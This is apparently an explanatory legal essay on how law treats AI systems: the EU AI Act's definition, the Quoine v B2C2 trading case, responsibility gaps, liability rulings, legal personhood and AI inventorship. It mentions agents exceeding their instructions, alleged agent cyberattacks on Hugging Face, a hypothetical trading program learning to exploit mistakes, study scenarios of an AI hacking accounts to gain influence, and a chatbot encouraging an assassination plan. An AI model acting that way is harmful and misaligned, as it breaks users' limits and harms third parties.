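For an applicant who earns €40,000 and has missed no payments, the total is −4 and the estimated probability of default is about 2 per cent. With two missed payments, the total is −1 and the probability is about 27 per cent. An analyst chose the two facts and the form of the equation, while the numbers −2, 1.5 and −0.05 came from training.

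The Commission accepts that such models can infer but says they do not go beyond basic data processing, and it suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Its wording is clumsy and could refer only to systems that speed up regression, but banks, lawyers and journalists have generally taken it to cover regression itself.

### The test applied

| Machine | Who or what produced the procedure | Closest passage in the guidelines | Likely result |
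|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine with twelve listed situations | The designer | Fixed rules that people programmed (paragraph 46) | Not an AI system |
| Coffee machine with a trained camera | Training set 10,000 numbers | Image classifiers trained on labelled pictures (34) | AI system |
| Logistic regression for loans | An analyst chose the factors, and training set their weights | Established methods such as regression (42) | Not an AI system, but disputed |
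| Medical expert system | Doctors and programmers | Knowledge that human experts encoded (39) | AI system |
| Samuel's checkers program, after training | Samuel, except for the weights | Learning from experience (37) | AI system |
| The same program with weights set by hand | Samuel | The chess program (48) | Not an AI system |
| Language model | Training, within a design by engineers | Predicting the next piece of a text (36) | AI system |

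No court has ruled on any of these machines. In five of the seven rows, the result depends on whether people wrote the whole procedure. If Samuel had guessed the 16 weights that training found and typed them in, for example, his program would have played exactly the same moves but would not have been an AI system. The definition depends partly on how a machine was made, so an inspector who sees only the finished program may be unable to apply it.

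### Expert systems and regression

The Act covers the expert system, even though people wrote every rule in it, while the Commission excludes the logistic regression, whose weights nobody wrote. A test based on whether people wrote the rules would classify both the other way.

Expert systems are hard to separate from ordinary software because, as the Linklaters lawyers put it in Conventus Law, "All computer programs use logic." The defence of including them is that recital 12 excludes rules that people define "to automatically execute operations", such as an instruction to close a valve when the pressure is too high, whereas a doctor's rule about meningitis is a piece of knowledge, and the machine works out what follows from it. With 50 possible symptoms there are about a quadrillion combinations, and no doctor has considered them all. But nobody has considered all of the 18 quadrillion multiplications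 that Dijkstra's multiplier handles by a written rule either, and nobody calls it AI. Somebody also wrote the steps that the inference engine follows.

This problem originates in the Act. Recital 12 names approaches based on encoded knowledge, and Article 10 has a special rule for high-risk AI systems that involve no training, so the legislators intended to cover some untrained systems. But the Commission's guidelines make the boundary harder to find. They count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI in one place, and in another mention "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart. They also list search among the techniques of AI but exclude the chess program, which works by searching.

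The Commission's reason for excluding regression is hard to reconcile with its own definition of basic data processing, which involves no learning or modelling at any stage. A regression is a model that gets its weights by learning. Long use is also a poor test, because expert systems date from the 1970s and Samuel's program is even older.

The coffee machine's camera is also hard to classify. It adds up numbers and reports a cup if the total is above zero. A logistic regression also adds up numbers, and gives a probability above 50 per cent if the total is above zero. The two calculations differ only in how many numbers they add and what the numbers stand for. The camera is therefore an AI system according to the passage on image classifiers, but the passage on regression may exclude it.

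Politics probably explains the exclusion of logistic regression better than logic does. The Commission's first proposal for the Act, in 2021, listed statistical approaches among the techniques of AI. Bertuzzi reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that a dispute between Commission departments over logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. A day later, he reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (2025) that the Commission had left it out, as the financial sector, and banks above all, had requested. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression does fall within the Act's definition.

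German banks and insurers argue in the German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) that anyone can see how each factor in a stand-alone regression affects the result, and can reproduce it. They accept that a regression may belong to an AI system if other parts of that system keep retraining it or choosing its factors. Their argument about legibility is sensible where foresight is concerned, because a person can check a formula with only three trained numbers, just as Samuel could print out his 16 weights. But it isn't a good reason to exempt regression as a method, because a regression on 10,000 camera points is much harder to read, and the argument doesn't address who chose the weights.

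### The lawyers' complaint and the Commission's answer

When the guidelines first appeared in February 2025, the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright wrote on its blog, Data Protection Report, that it saw no obvious logic behind the examples. The firm suspected that the Commission was really separating basic rules from complex ones, whether or not humans had written them. The Linklaters lawyers compared the definition to an elephant, which is easy to recognise but hard to define.

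The final text, which the Commission adopted that July, still contains the passages they criticised. The Commission also answers in general terms, saying that the definition "should not be applied mechanically", that each system needs its own assessment, and that no complete list is possible. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

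This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants a complete list, since a law about technology has to cover machines that do not exist yet, but it doesn't answer the complaint about reasons. Someone who assesses a system individually still has to know what to look for. The guidelines offer several tests, which give different answers for the same machine: who wrote the rules, how well the system performs, how old its method is and whether it adjusts its own decisions.

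### What follows for an AI system

For many systems, the answer makes little practical difference. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. That is a slight exaggeration, because Article 4 requires all providers, and all organisations that use AI systems professionally, to support their staff in learning about AI. The heavier duties apply to a few groups:

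- Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as some forms of manipulation and social scoring. Data Protection Report gives the maximum fine as 7 per cent of a company's annual worldwide turnover.
- High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or job applications. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Breaking these rules can cost up to 3 per cent of turnover.
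- Article 50 requires some systems to be open about what they are. People talking to a chatbot, for example, should know that it is a machine.

The coffee machine's camera would probably count as a safety component, because its failure could scald someone. It would be high-risk only if other European product law covered the machine and required an outside body to assess it, which is unlikely for an office coffee machine. The Therac-25 would fall outside the Act, since people wrote its whole program, although laws on medical devices would still apply. Knowing whether a machine is AI is therefore little help in judging how dangerous it is.

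The Act also excludes purely military systems and most research and testing done before a system goes on the market. OpenAI's agents would easily meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but even if their security test had taken place in the Union, it would probably have been exempt as testing, at least until the agents left the test computers. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as the ones those agents used.

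The Linklaters lawyers think the vague definition may not matter much, because systems subject to heavy duties will usually be sophisticated enough to count as AI under any interpretation. Lending is an exception. One bank may score borrowers with a neural network and another with logistic regression, and both may refuse the same person a loan. If the guidelines are right, only the first bank must meet the duties for high-risk systems. Norton Rose Fulbright expected the exclusion to be "hugely impactful" for credit and for life and health insurance.

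### After the amendments of 2026

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act but did not change its definition of an AI system. Their *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed only one existing definition, that of a safety component. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to a summary by the European Parliament, these duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products as safety components.

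The French site DDG reported that a committee of the Parliament had proposed adding "actions" to the outputs in the definition, so that it would clearly cover AI agents. The final text does not include this, but the definition probably covers agents anyway. The guidelines describe a decision as something a system can carry through to an outcome without any human intervention, which includes an agent editing files or booking a flight.

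The Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The provider has to foresee the kind of image, even though nobody could list the individual images in advance.

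The argument about regression continues. In April 2026, the German Banking Industry Committee wrote that there were signs the Commission's AI Office might be reconsidering its view and extending the definition to common statistical methods. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, published in May, repeats Article 3(1) and refers readers to the 2025 guidelines. In June, the German actuaries' association, DAV (2026), still saw considerable room for interpretation on linear and logistic regression.

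The Court of Justice may address some of these questions before the Commission does. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers in which a court expert prepared his report with software that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence". The Sofia District Court asked whether such software is a high-risk AI system. The case was still pending in August 2026. The judges could avoid applying the definition of an AI system by deciding only that the high-risk category covers software used by or for courts, and not an expert's own tools. If they do apply the definition, they will first have to find out whether the expert's program learned from data or only performed calculations that someone had programmed.

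## Who answers when a machine's own act causes loss or harm

Who bears a loss can also depend on whether a program learned from data or only followed written rules. One night in April 2017, trading programs on an exchange in Singapore sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times its market price while nobody was watching. The company that ran the exchange cancelled the sales the next day, and the seller sued. All the programs involved followed written rules, and the judges relied on this so heavily that their reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI system.

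### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran the exchange, where customers swapped one cryptocurrency for another. It was also the main market maker there, a trader that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can always find someone to trade with. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place its offers. B2C2, an English company, was a much smaller market maker. One of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost all of its trading program.

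The Singapore Court of Appeal, in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), described what happened:

1. On April 13, Quoine changed the passwords of several systems but forgot to update the program that fetched prices. The program stopped placing offers to trade bitcoin and ether, another cryptocurrency. Someone had switched off the warning that should have reported this.
2. Over the next six days, other traders took up the remaining offers until hardly any were left.
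3. Two customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software checked whether they could repay it by working out what the ether would cost at the prices on offer. With so few offers left, it concluded that they might not be able to, and ordered ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. In case there were too few, Boonen had given it a fixed price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, so that it would always have a number to work with. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins.
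5. The exchange matched the orders and moved the money.

B2C2 gave up about 309 ether, worth about 12.4 bitcoins, and received 3,092.5 bitcoins. Pulsar, one of the two customers, owned only about 13.5 bitcoins, but the exchange sold roughly 3,000 on its behalf because its designers had not included a check to prevent it from selling more than a customer owned.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades. B2C2 objected that Quoine's terms described a completed trade as irreversible.

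People had written every step, including the number 10, and each program followed its code. The result still surprised everyone, as it had with the Therac-25.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main defence was that the two customers had made a mistake. A contract usually binds people even if they were mistaken when they made it. Singapore's courts make an exception when one side is wrong about an important term, such as the price, and the other side knows it. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the Singapore International Commercial Court cited a case in which an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from $3,854 to $66. Before the shop noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some buyers sued for delivery and lost because the judges found that they had known the price was wrong.

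When two programs make a contract at midnight, nobody on either side knows about it. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, therefore had to decide whose knowledge counted. In a passage the Singapore Court of Appeal quotes, he compared trading software with a kitchen blender. The person who puts in the ingredients and switches on the blender causes it to work, so a court would consider what that person knew at the time. He thought trading software was different because the programmer determines how it behaves, not the person who turns it on. He therefore considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known and intended when writing the relevant part.

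Boonen had first set the fixed price at "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 and later to 10. Thorley accepted that Boonen mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. Boonen knew that the exchange might run out of offers, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would buy at his price and had not considered in detail how that might happen. He therefore did not know that a buyer at that price would be making a mistake, and Quoine lost. Thorley did not order Quoine to hand over the bitcoins, because they had become far more valuable by then, and he left the amount of damages to a later hearing.

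Four of the five appeal judges agreed with him about the contract. They thought the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the contract. Even if the mistake had been about a term, Quoine would have had to show that Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price, and that he had set out to exploit this. The judges also took into account anything he learned between writing the program and the night of the trades, because otherwise a programmer who discovered somebody's mistake could keep quiet and leave the program running.

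The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine cancel the trades. He wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally. He thought the court should consider what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had broken down, as Boonen did at 6.15. Mance pointed out that the same thing could have happened without any carelessness, if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He would have allowed cancellation only where it harmed no third party. B2C2's program had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoins on other exchanges, but nobody argued that those sales prevented cancellation.

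The majority answered that the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This approach gives certainty, and an exchange that wants to cancel absurd trades can reserve the right to do so in its contracts. Quoine had put such a clause in a risk statement on its website, but it had not told its customers that the statement changed their contracts. Mance's test would be harder to apply to a price twice the market rate than to one 250 times that rate.

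### Programs that nobody wrote

All the judges stressed that B2C2's program was "deterministic". The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always produces the same output from the same input. It then added, as though this meant the same thing, that the program would do just what it had been programmed to do and could not develop its own responses.

But a program can have one of these properties without the other. The coffee machine's camera is deterministic because it always gives the same answer for the same picture, yet nobody chose its 10,000 numbers. Engineers can run a language model deterministically too. The judges' method worked because Boonen had chosen the number 10 and could explain why. If the number had come from training, he could have explained only what he had trained the program to achieve.

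Suppose B2C2 had trained a program to make as much profit as possible, and it had learned to quote absurd prices whenever offers ran short because this had sometimes been profitable. The program would be exploiting other people's mistakes, though nobody at B2C2 had intended this. Under the majority's approach, B2C2 could probably keep the money unless somebody there knew, or ought to have known, what the program had learned. Mance's approach would need no change, because it depends on how the trade looks to a reasonable trader, not on how anyone made the program. This considerable advantage may matter more as trained programs replace written ones.

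The judges did not decide such a case. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The majority limited its rule to deterministic programs.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a rule for both kinds of program in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. The Model Law covers computer systems that can act without a person reviewing each action. The parties can agree in advance who is bound by what a system does. If they have not, the action counts as that of the person who uses the system to perform it, regardless of what a programmer knew.

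Under a separate article, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. Whether B2C2 should have known this depends on which moment a court considers. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades at midnight, but Boonen understood the position by breakfast. A court applying this article could therefore side with either Mance or the majority.

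### The argument for a responsibility gap

Traders can decide whether to accept the risks of dealing through programs, but someone whom a machine injures usually had no such choice. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" and argued that machines which learn create such gaps. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, summarises his argument and applies it to AI agents. It has roughly these steps:

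1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee what it would do.
2. The manufacturer of a learning machine cannot foresee what it will do.
3. Its user cannot foresee this either, even after giving it a task.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible, because the law does not treat it as a person and it has no intentions in the legal sense.
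5. Nobody is therefore responsible, and society must either do without such machines or accept the gap.

The second step is right about procedures, as the language models that add numbers illustrate. It is less convincing about harm, because people can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing how it will happen. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts require only that the kind of accident be foreseeable. One case it cites is *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963. Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The Post Office was liable because anyone could see that a lamp might burn a child, even though nobody could have expected an explosion.

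The maker of the coffee machine is in a similar position. It cannot predict which pictures the camera will get wrong, but it knows that if the camera detects a cup that isn't there, the machine will pour hot water with nothing underneath. Blycha and colleagues argue similarly that organisations using AI agents ought to know that agents can exceed their instructions, because this has happened in well-known incidents. An agent's unpredictability is then part of the risk these organisations can foresee, so they can no longer use it as an excuse.

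This argument closes much of the gap, but its result depends on how broadly one describes the harm. "The agent may do something it was not authorised to do" covers both a wrong hotel booking and a break-in at another company. If that description is enough, almost anything an agent does is foreseeable. Blycha and colleagues also propose a system in which every agent would be registered to a person or company, so they have an interest in finding that existing law demands strong precautions.

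The first step is the weakest, at least for compensation. Courts can order someone to pay without thinking that person wicked. Employers, for example, pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employer did not foresee it.

### Crimes without a guilty mind

Criminal law is less flexible, because most serious crimes require intention, knowledge or recklessness. Krook describes an agent whose user asks for something legal. To achieve it, the agent plans a crime and hires people through an online job platform, giving each a small task that looks innocent. The user did not want a crime, the hired people did not know about one, and the agent has no guilty mind in law. Some agents can already hire people. One posted a job on the site RentAHuman to meet a man named David outside a club in Barcelona and give him a cold Pepsi.

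An English case comes fairly close to the reverse situation, in which a machine encourages a person. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot called Sarai that he was an assassin. It replied, "I'm impressed." When he said his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this very wise. He was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks an English court would probably have convicted a human friend who said the same things, since judges have held that even the words "oh goody" can be enough encouragement. But the judge made no finding about whether the chatbot was culpable, and did not focus on the company behind it. Because Chail answered for the crime himself, nobody had to answer for the chatbot's part in it.

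Krook would close the remaining gap by making users and hired helpers criminally liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Developers would be liable for harm to the public. But a conviction, unlike an order to pay, expresses blame, and someone who asked an agent for something lawful and took reasonable care may not deserve any. Matthias's first step is therefore persuasive here.

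### Defendants who blamed the software

In civil cases, organisations have tried to avoid liability by blaming their software, with little success. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could buy a ticket straight away and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that said the airline did not give this reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims.

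Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it a remarkable submission. In February 2024, the tribunal decided that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

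The decision is famous, but it does not bind other courts. It also reveals little about AI, because Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked. It might have been a language model or a list of prewritten answers. The tribunal did not need to know which, since the airline had offered the chatbot to customers either way.

A claim against Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, depends more on what the software does. Derek Mobley says its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with other companies. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday, meaning the company rather than its software, had acted as those employers' agent. The judge distinguished software that mechanically applies an employer's criteria from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. The ruling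 did not decide whether anyone had discriminated, but it suggests that a program's maker may become liable alongside its user as the program's role in a decision grows.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system that allegedly caused the harm.

Under AB 316, defendants can still argue that their AI did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. A person who sues for negligence must still show that the defendant was careless. The law stops defendants from relying on the fourth and fifth steps of Matthias's argument, that the machine acted by itself and so nobody is responsible, but it leaves the second step open to dispute in court.

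California is testing what counts as carelessness in a much larger case. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. It claims the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. These allegations concern decisions people at OpenAI made. If the state can prove them, it will not need to show that anyone foresaw which company the agents would attack.

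### Liability without fault

The European Union has gone further for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether it comes inside a machine or over the internet. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

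A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. So if the coffee machine's camera mistakes a hand for a cup and the machine scalds someone, it makes no difference that the designer had never thought of hands. The victim also does not have to identify which of the 10,000 numbers caused the mistake.

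This works because a manufacturer can use an error rate to plan for such payments without foreseeing any individual accident. Suppose its machines pour a million drinks a year and the camera makes 2,000 errors. If one error in a hundred scalds someone and each injury costs €5,000, the manufacturer will pay for about 20 injuries, or €100,000 a year. It can add ten cents to the price of each drink, buy insurance, or improve the camera if that is cheaper.

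The calculation depends on accidents being frequent, similar and independent. The attack on Hugging Face was none of these, and an insurer could not have used a list of earlier attacks to work out what to charge. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for AI agents could discourage people from using them unless there are practical ways to manage and insure the risk. That may be true, but without such liability, the people whom the agents harm have to bear the risk.

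Foresight still matters under the directive. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. A manufacturer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, so the maker of the camera could hardly use the defence if a test with pictures of hands would have revealed the problem.

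Proving a defect can still be difficult. If a machine pours hot water over someone's hand in ordinary use, the malfunction is obvious, and under the directive courts must presume a defect. But if a medical program misses a tumour, that single miss does not show that the program was less safe than patients could expect, because even very good programs and doctors miss some. The patient might need the program's error rate, its test data and the results of other programs. They must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

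To reduce this difficulty, the directive lets courts order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if the claim is plausible. It also requires them to presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the injured person has shown that it is likely. A patient can still lose, because the manufacturer can try to disprove what the court has presumed.

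The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, and only individuals can claim. Moffatt's fare, B2C2's bitcoins and the harm from the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but in 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims for losses outside the existing directive therefore still depend on contracts and national negligence laws.

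### Where people put the blame

Judges and legislators have mostly held a company responsible rather than the machine. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found in a series of experiments that ordinary people do not necessarily do the same. In the first, 50 people read a story in which a user tells an AI system to generate money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. They rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2 as causes of the losses, and 78.4 and 45 for blame.

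In the second experiment, each participant read one of three versions of the story. In one version, the user tells the AI to hack the accounts. In another, as before, the user sets the goal and the AI chooses the method. In the third, the AI chooses both, because it concludes that money would give it more influence over society.

| What the AI decides | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Could foresee the outcome: AI / user |
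|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.2 / 82.0 | 47.4 / 86.7 | 51.9 / 81.0 |
| The method | 79.5 / 50.9 | 73.7 / 49.7 | 68.9 / 42.3 |
| The goal and the method | 78.1 / 48.0 | 73.2 / 49.4 | 69.3 / 41.3 |

When the user decided everything, participants treated the AI much like a tool and mainly blamed the user, even though the AI carried out the theft. Once the AI chose the method, they mainly blamed the AI. Letting it choose the goal as well made almost no further difference. In participants' own explanations of the first story, 26 per cent of responses referred to intention or foresight, 20 per cent to autonomy and 18 per cent to the breaking of norms.

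Other experiments in the series suggest that people do not simply prefer to blame machines. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. When the story also included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and rated the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause.

The experiments have clear limits. The participants were English speakers from Britain and the United States, recruited online, and the stories were all about one kind of crime. The group sizes reported for the second experiment add up to 162, but Carro and Lagnado recruited 159 people. This discrepancy is far too small to explain the differences in the table. More importantly, nobody had to decide who should pay. Participants could give the AI a high blame score at no cost to anyone, whereas a court that blames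 an AI system leaves the victim without compensation.

The results help explain why a law like AB 316 might be useful. Jurors who hear that an AI system chose its own method may blame the system, and a defendant would want to encourage this. The experiment with the developer suggests that jurors would also be willing to hold a company responsible if someone reminds them that it built the system.

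### Making the machine a legal person

A court could order an AI system to pay only if the system were a legal person, able to own money and be sued. Companies are legal persons, so a legal person need not be human. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a special status as "electronic persons" responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields objected in an open letter. By 2020, the Parliament had changed its position and stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

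Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the natural environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. People and companies remain answerable for their machines under these laws, but the laws do not settle which person or company has to answer in a given case.

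Krook considers whether AI agents should be criminally responsible themselves and finds the idea impractical. Making an agent a legal person would also give victims someone to sue, but it could let the developer escape liability. An AI system has only the money someone gives it, so if a developer could turn its agent into a legal person and give it €10,000, a victim with a claim for €1 million might recover only the €10,000. Limited companies already let their owners restrict their losses in this way, but companies have directors, who have legal duties and can go to prison. An agent that ran itself would have nobody in that position.

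An AI system might get much of the practical effect of legal personhood without becoming a legal person. In 2015, the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing company law could allow this. Someone founds a limited liability company, adopts rules that oblige it to do whatever a program decides, and then leaves it with no human members. The company can still own property and make contracts, and the program controls it. Other lawyers dispute that American statutes allow this, and a court might well look for the founder behind such a company. But a law that only barred AI from being a legal person would not prevent the arrangement, because the company would be the legal person.

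## Inventions and images: when the law credits the user of an AI system

A machine's own procedure can also produce something people want to own, such as a new drug or a prize-winning picture. Somebody has to bear a loss caused by a machine, whatever a court decides, but a court can decide that nobody owns a drug or a picture, leaving everyone free to copy it.

In the United States, whether the law credits the user of an AI system depends partly on whether patent or copyright law applies. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. Copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a text, picture or other work. The right to a patent starts with the inventor and copyright starts with the author, so applying either law to an AI system's output requires deciding who, if anyone, invented or created it.

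### Thaler's beacon

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has taken this question to court in both fields. He built an AI system called DABUS and used it to generate a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022) explains that Thaler named DABUS as the sole inventor on his patent applications and claimed that neither he nor anyone else met the usual criteria for an inventor.

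In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for American patent cases, ruled against Thaler because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022) recounts that the judges relied on dictionaries and an earlier Supreme Court statement that an individual is ordinarily a human being. They did not need to find out how DABUS worked or whether Thaler had contributed nothing. They left open what happens when a person invents something with an AI system's help. Legal personhood would not have qualified DABUS as an inventor, since companies are legal persons that can own patents but cannot be inventors.

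### What an inventor has to conceive

Judges decide who invented something by asking who conceived it. The leading case, from 1994, is about AZT, the first drug for HIV. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of treating HIV infection with AZT, an existing compound. They sent samples to the National Institutes of Health, whose researchers showed that it worked against the virus in human cells. Rival manufacturers argued that these researchers were inventors too. The court disagreed for five of the six patents, because the company's scientists had the complete idea before the results arrived, even though they did not know whether it would work.

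The US Patent and Trademark Office applies the same test to inventions that people make with AI. According to USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), conception has three main parts:

1. The inventor must have "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough.
2. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experiments.
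3. The idea must have formed in the inventor's mind.

Human conception has to cover everything the patent claims. In Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, a law firm advises making sure that at least one human conceived each element.

The guidance replaced a version from February 2024, which applied a test for joint inventors and required a person to make a significant contribution. Under that version, recognising the value of a system's output was not necessarily enough, but designing a prompt around a specific problem might be. The Office withdrew it because the test for joint inventors compares people with each other, and an AI system is not a person. Rich and Borella (2025) attribute the change to a new administration, since both versions rest on the same court decisions. They describe it as a change of emphasis that encourages examiners to grant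 patents more readily.

The new guidance calls AI systems "instruments used by human inventors" and compares them to laboratory equipment and research databases. The Office writes that they may "generate ideas" but remain tools of the person who conceived the invention.

### A molecule the chemist had not thought of

Suppose a chemist wants to stop a parasite by blocking one of its enzymes. She gives a model the shape of the enzyme and asks for a molecule that would stick to it. The model returns a structure she had not thought of. She makes it, and it works.

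When she typed the request, she had a goal, but a goal is not conception. After reading the answer, she can describe every atom and knows how to make the molecule, so she meets the first two parts of the test. The third part is harder to meet because if a colleague had handed her the same drawing, the colleague would be the inventor, and she could not become one by reading it.

But people can invent things by accident. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a gas cylinder that seemed to be empty and found a white powder inside. The gas had turned into the material we now call Teflon. Plunkett got the patent, although he had not been looking for the material, and nobody would call the cylinder the inventor. If a model is like laboratory equipment, the chemist who uses it is in a similar position to Plunkett.

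But Plunkett got only a substance from the cylinder and had to work out what it was and what it could do. The model gave the chemist a complete description of a solution, and conception consists of having such a description in mind. The Office's comparison with equipment therefore doesn't settle her case. Under that comparison, an AI system remains the tool of whoever conceived the invention, but it's still possible that nobody did.

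She would probably get her patent anyway, because the Office presumes that applicants have named the right inventors. The question would come up later, if she sued a competitor for copying the molecule. The competitor could demand her records, including the prompts, and argue that the patent is invalid because she didn't conceive what it claims. Improving the molecule might not make the patent valid. If she replaced one group of atoms because it would break down in the stomach, she would have conceived that change, but the claim would still include the rest of the structure, which came from the model.

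### Sarony's camera

American courts faced a similar question about pictures in the 19th century. In 1882 the New York photographer Napoleon Sarony took a portrait of Oscar Wilde, and the Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company printed 85,000 copies without permission. When Sarony sued, the company argued that a photograph has no author, because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it.

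The Supreme Court ruled for Sarony in 1884, in *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*. He had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and drawn out the expression he wanted, so the picture gave visible form to his own idea. The Court left open whether an ordinary photograph, taken with less care, would also qualify for copyright, but later courts have protected nearly all such photographs.

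Sarony could see Wilde, the costume and the light before he exposed the plate, and he knew how they would look on it. He did not make the chemicals on the plate react to light, and he didn't need to understand the reaction. But the camera was a mere tool in the sense that his choices determined what appeared in the picture.

### A picture without a human author

Thaler's second case began with a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, made by another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine. According to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, Thaler described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine" in his application to the US Copyright Office. He listed the machine as the only author and himself as the owner. The Office refused to register it.

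In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, holding that a copyrighted work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". A company can count as the author of what its employees create, but a human still has to create it. The judges pointed out that many rules in the Copyright Act are written for human authors. For example, copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children.

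Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* notes that he had given up this argument by naming the machine as the author on the form. The judges therefore never considered how much a person must contribute to an AI-generated work to be its author.

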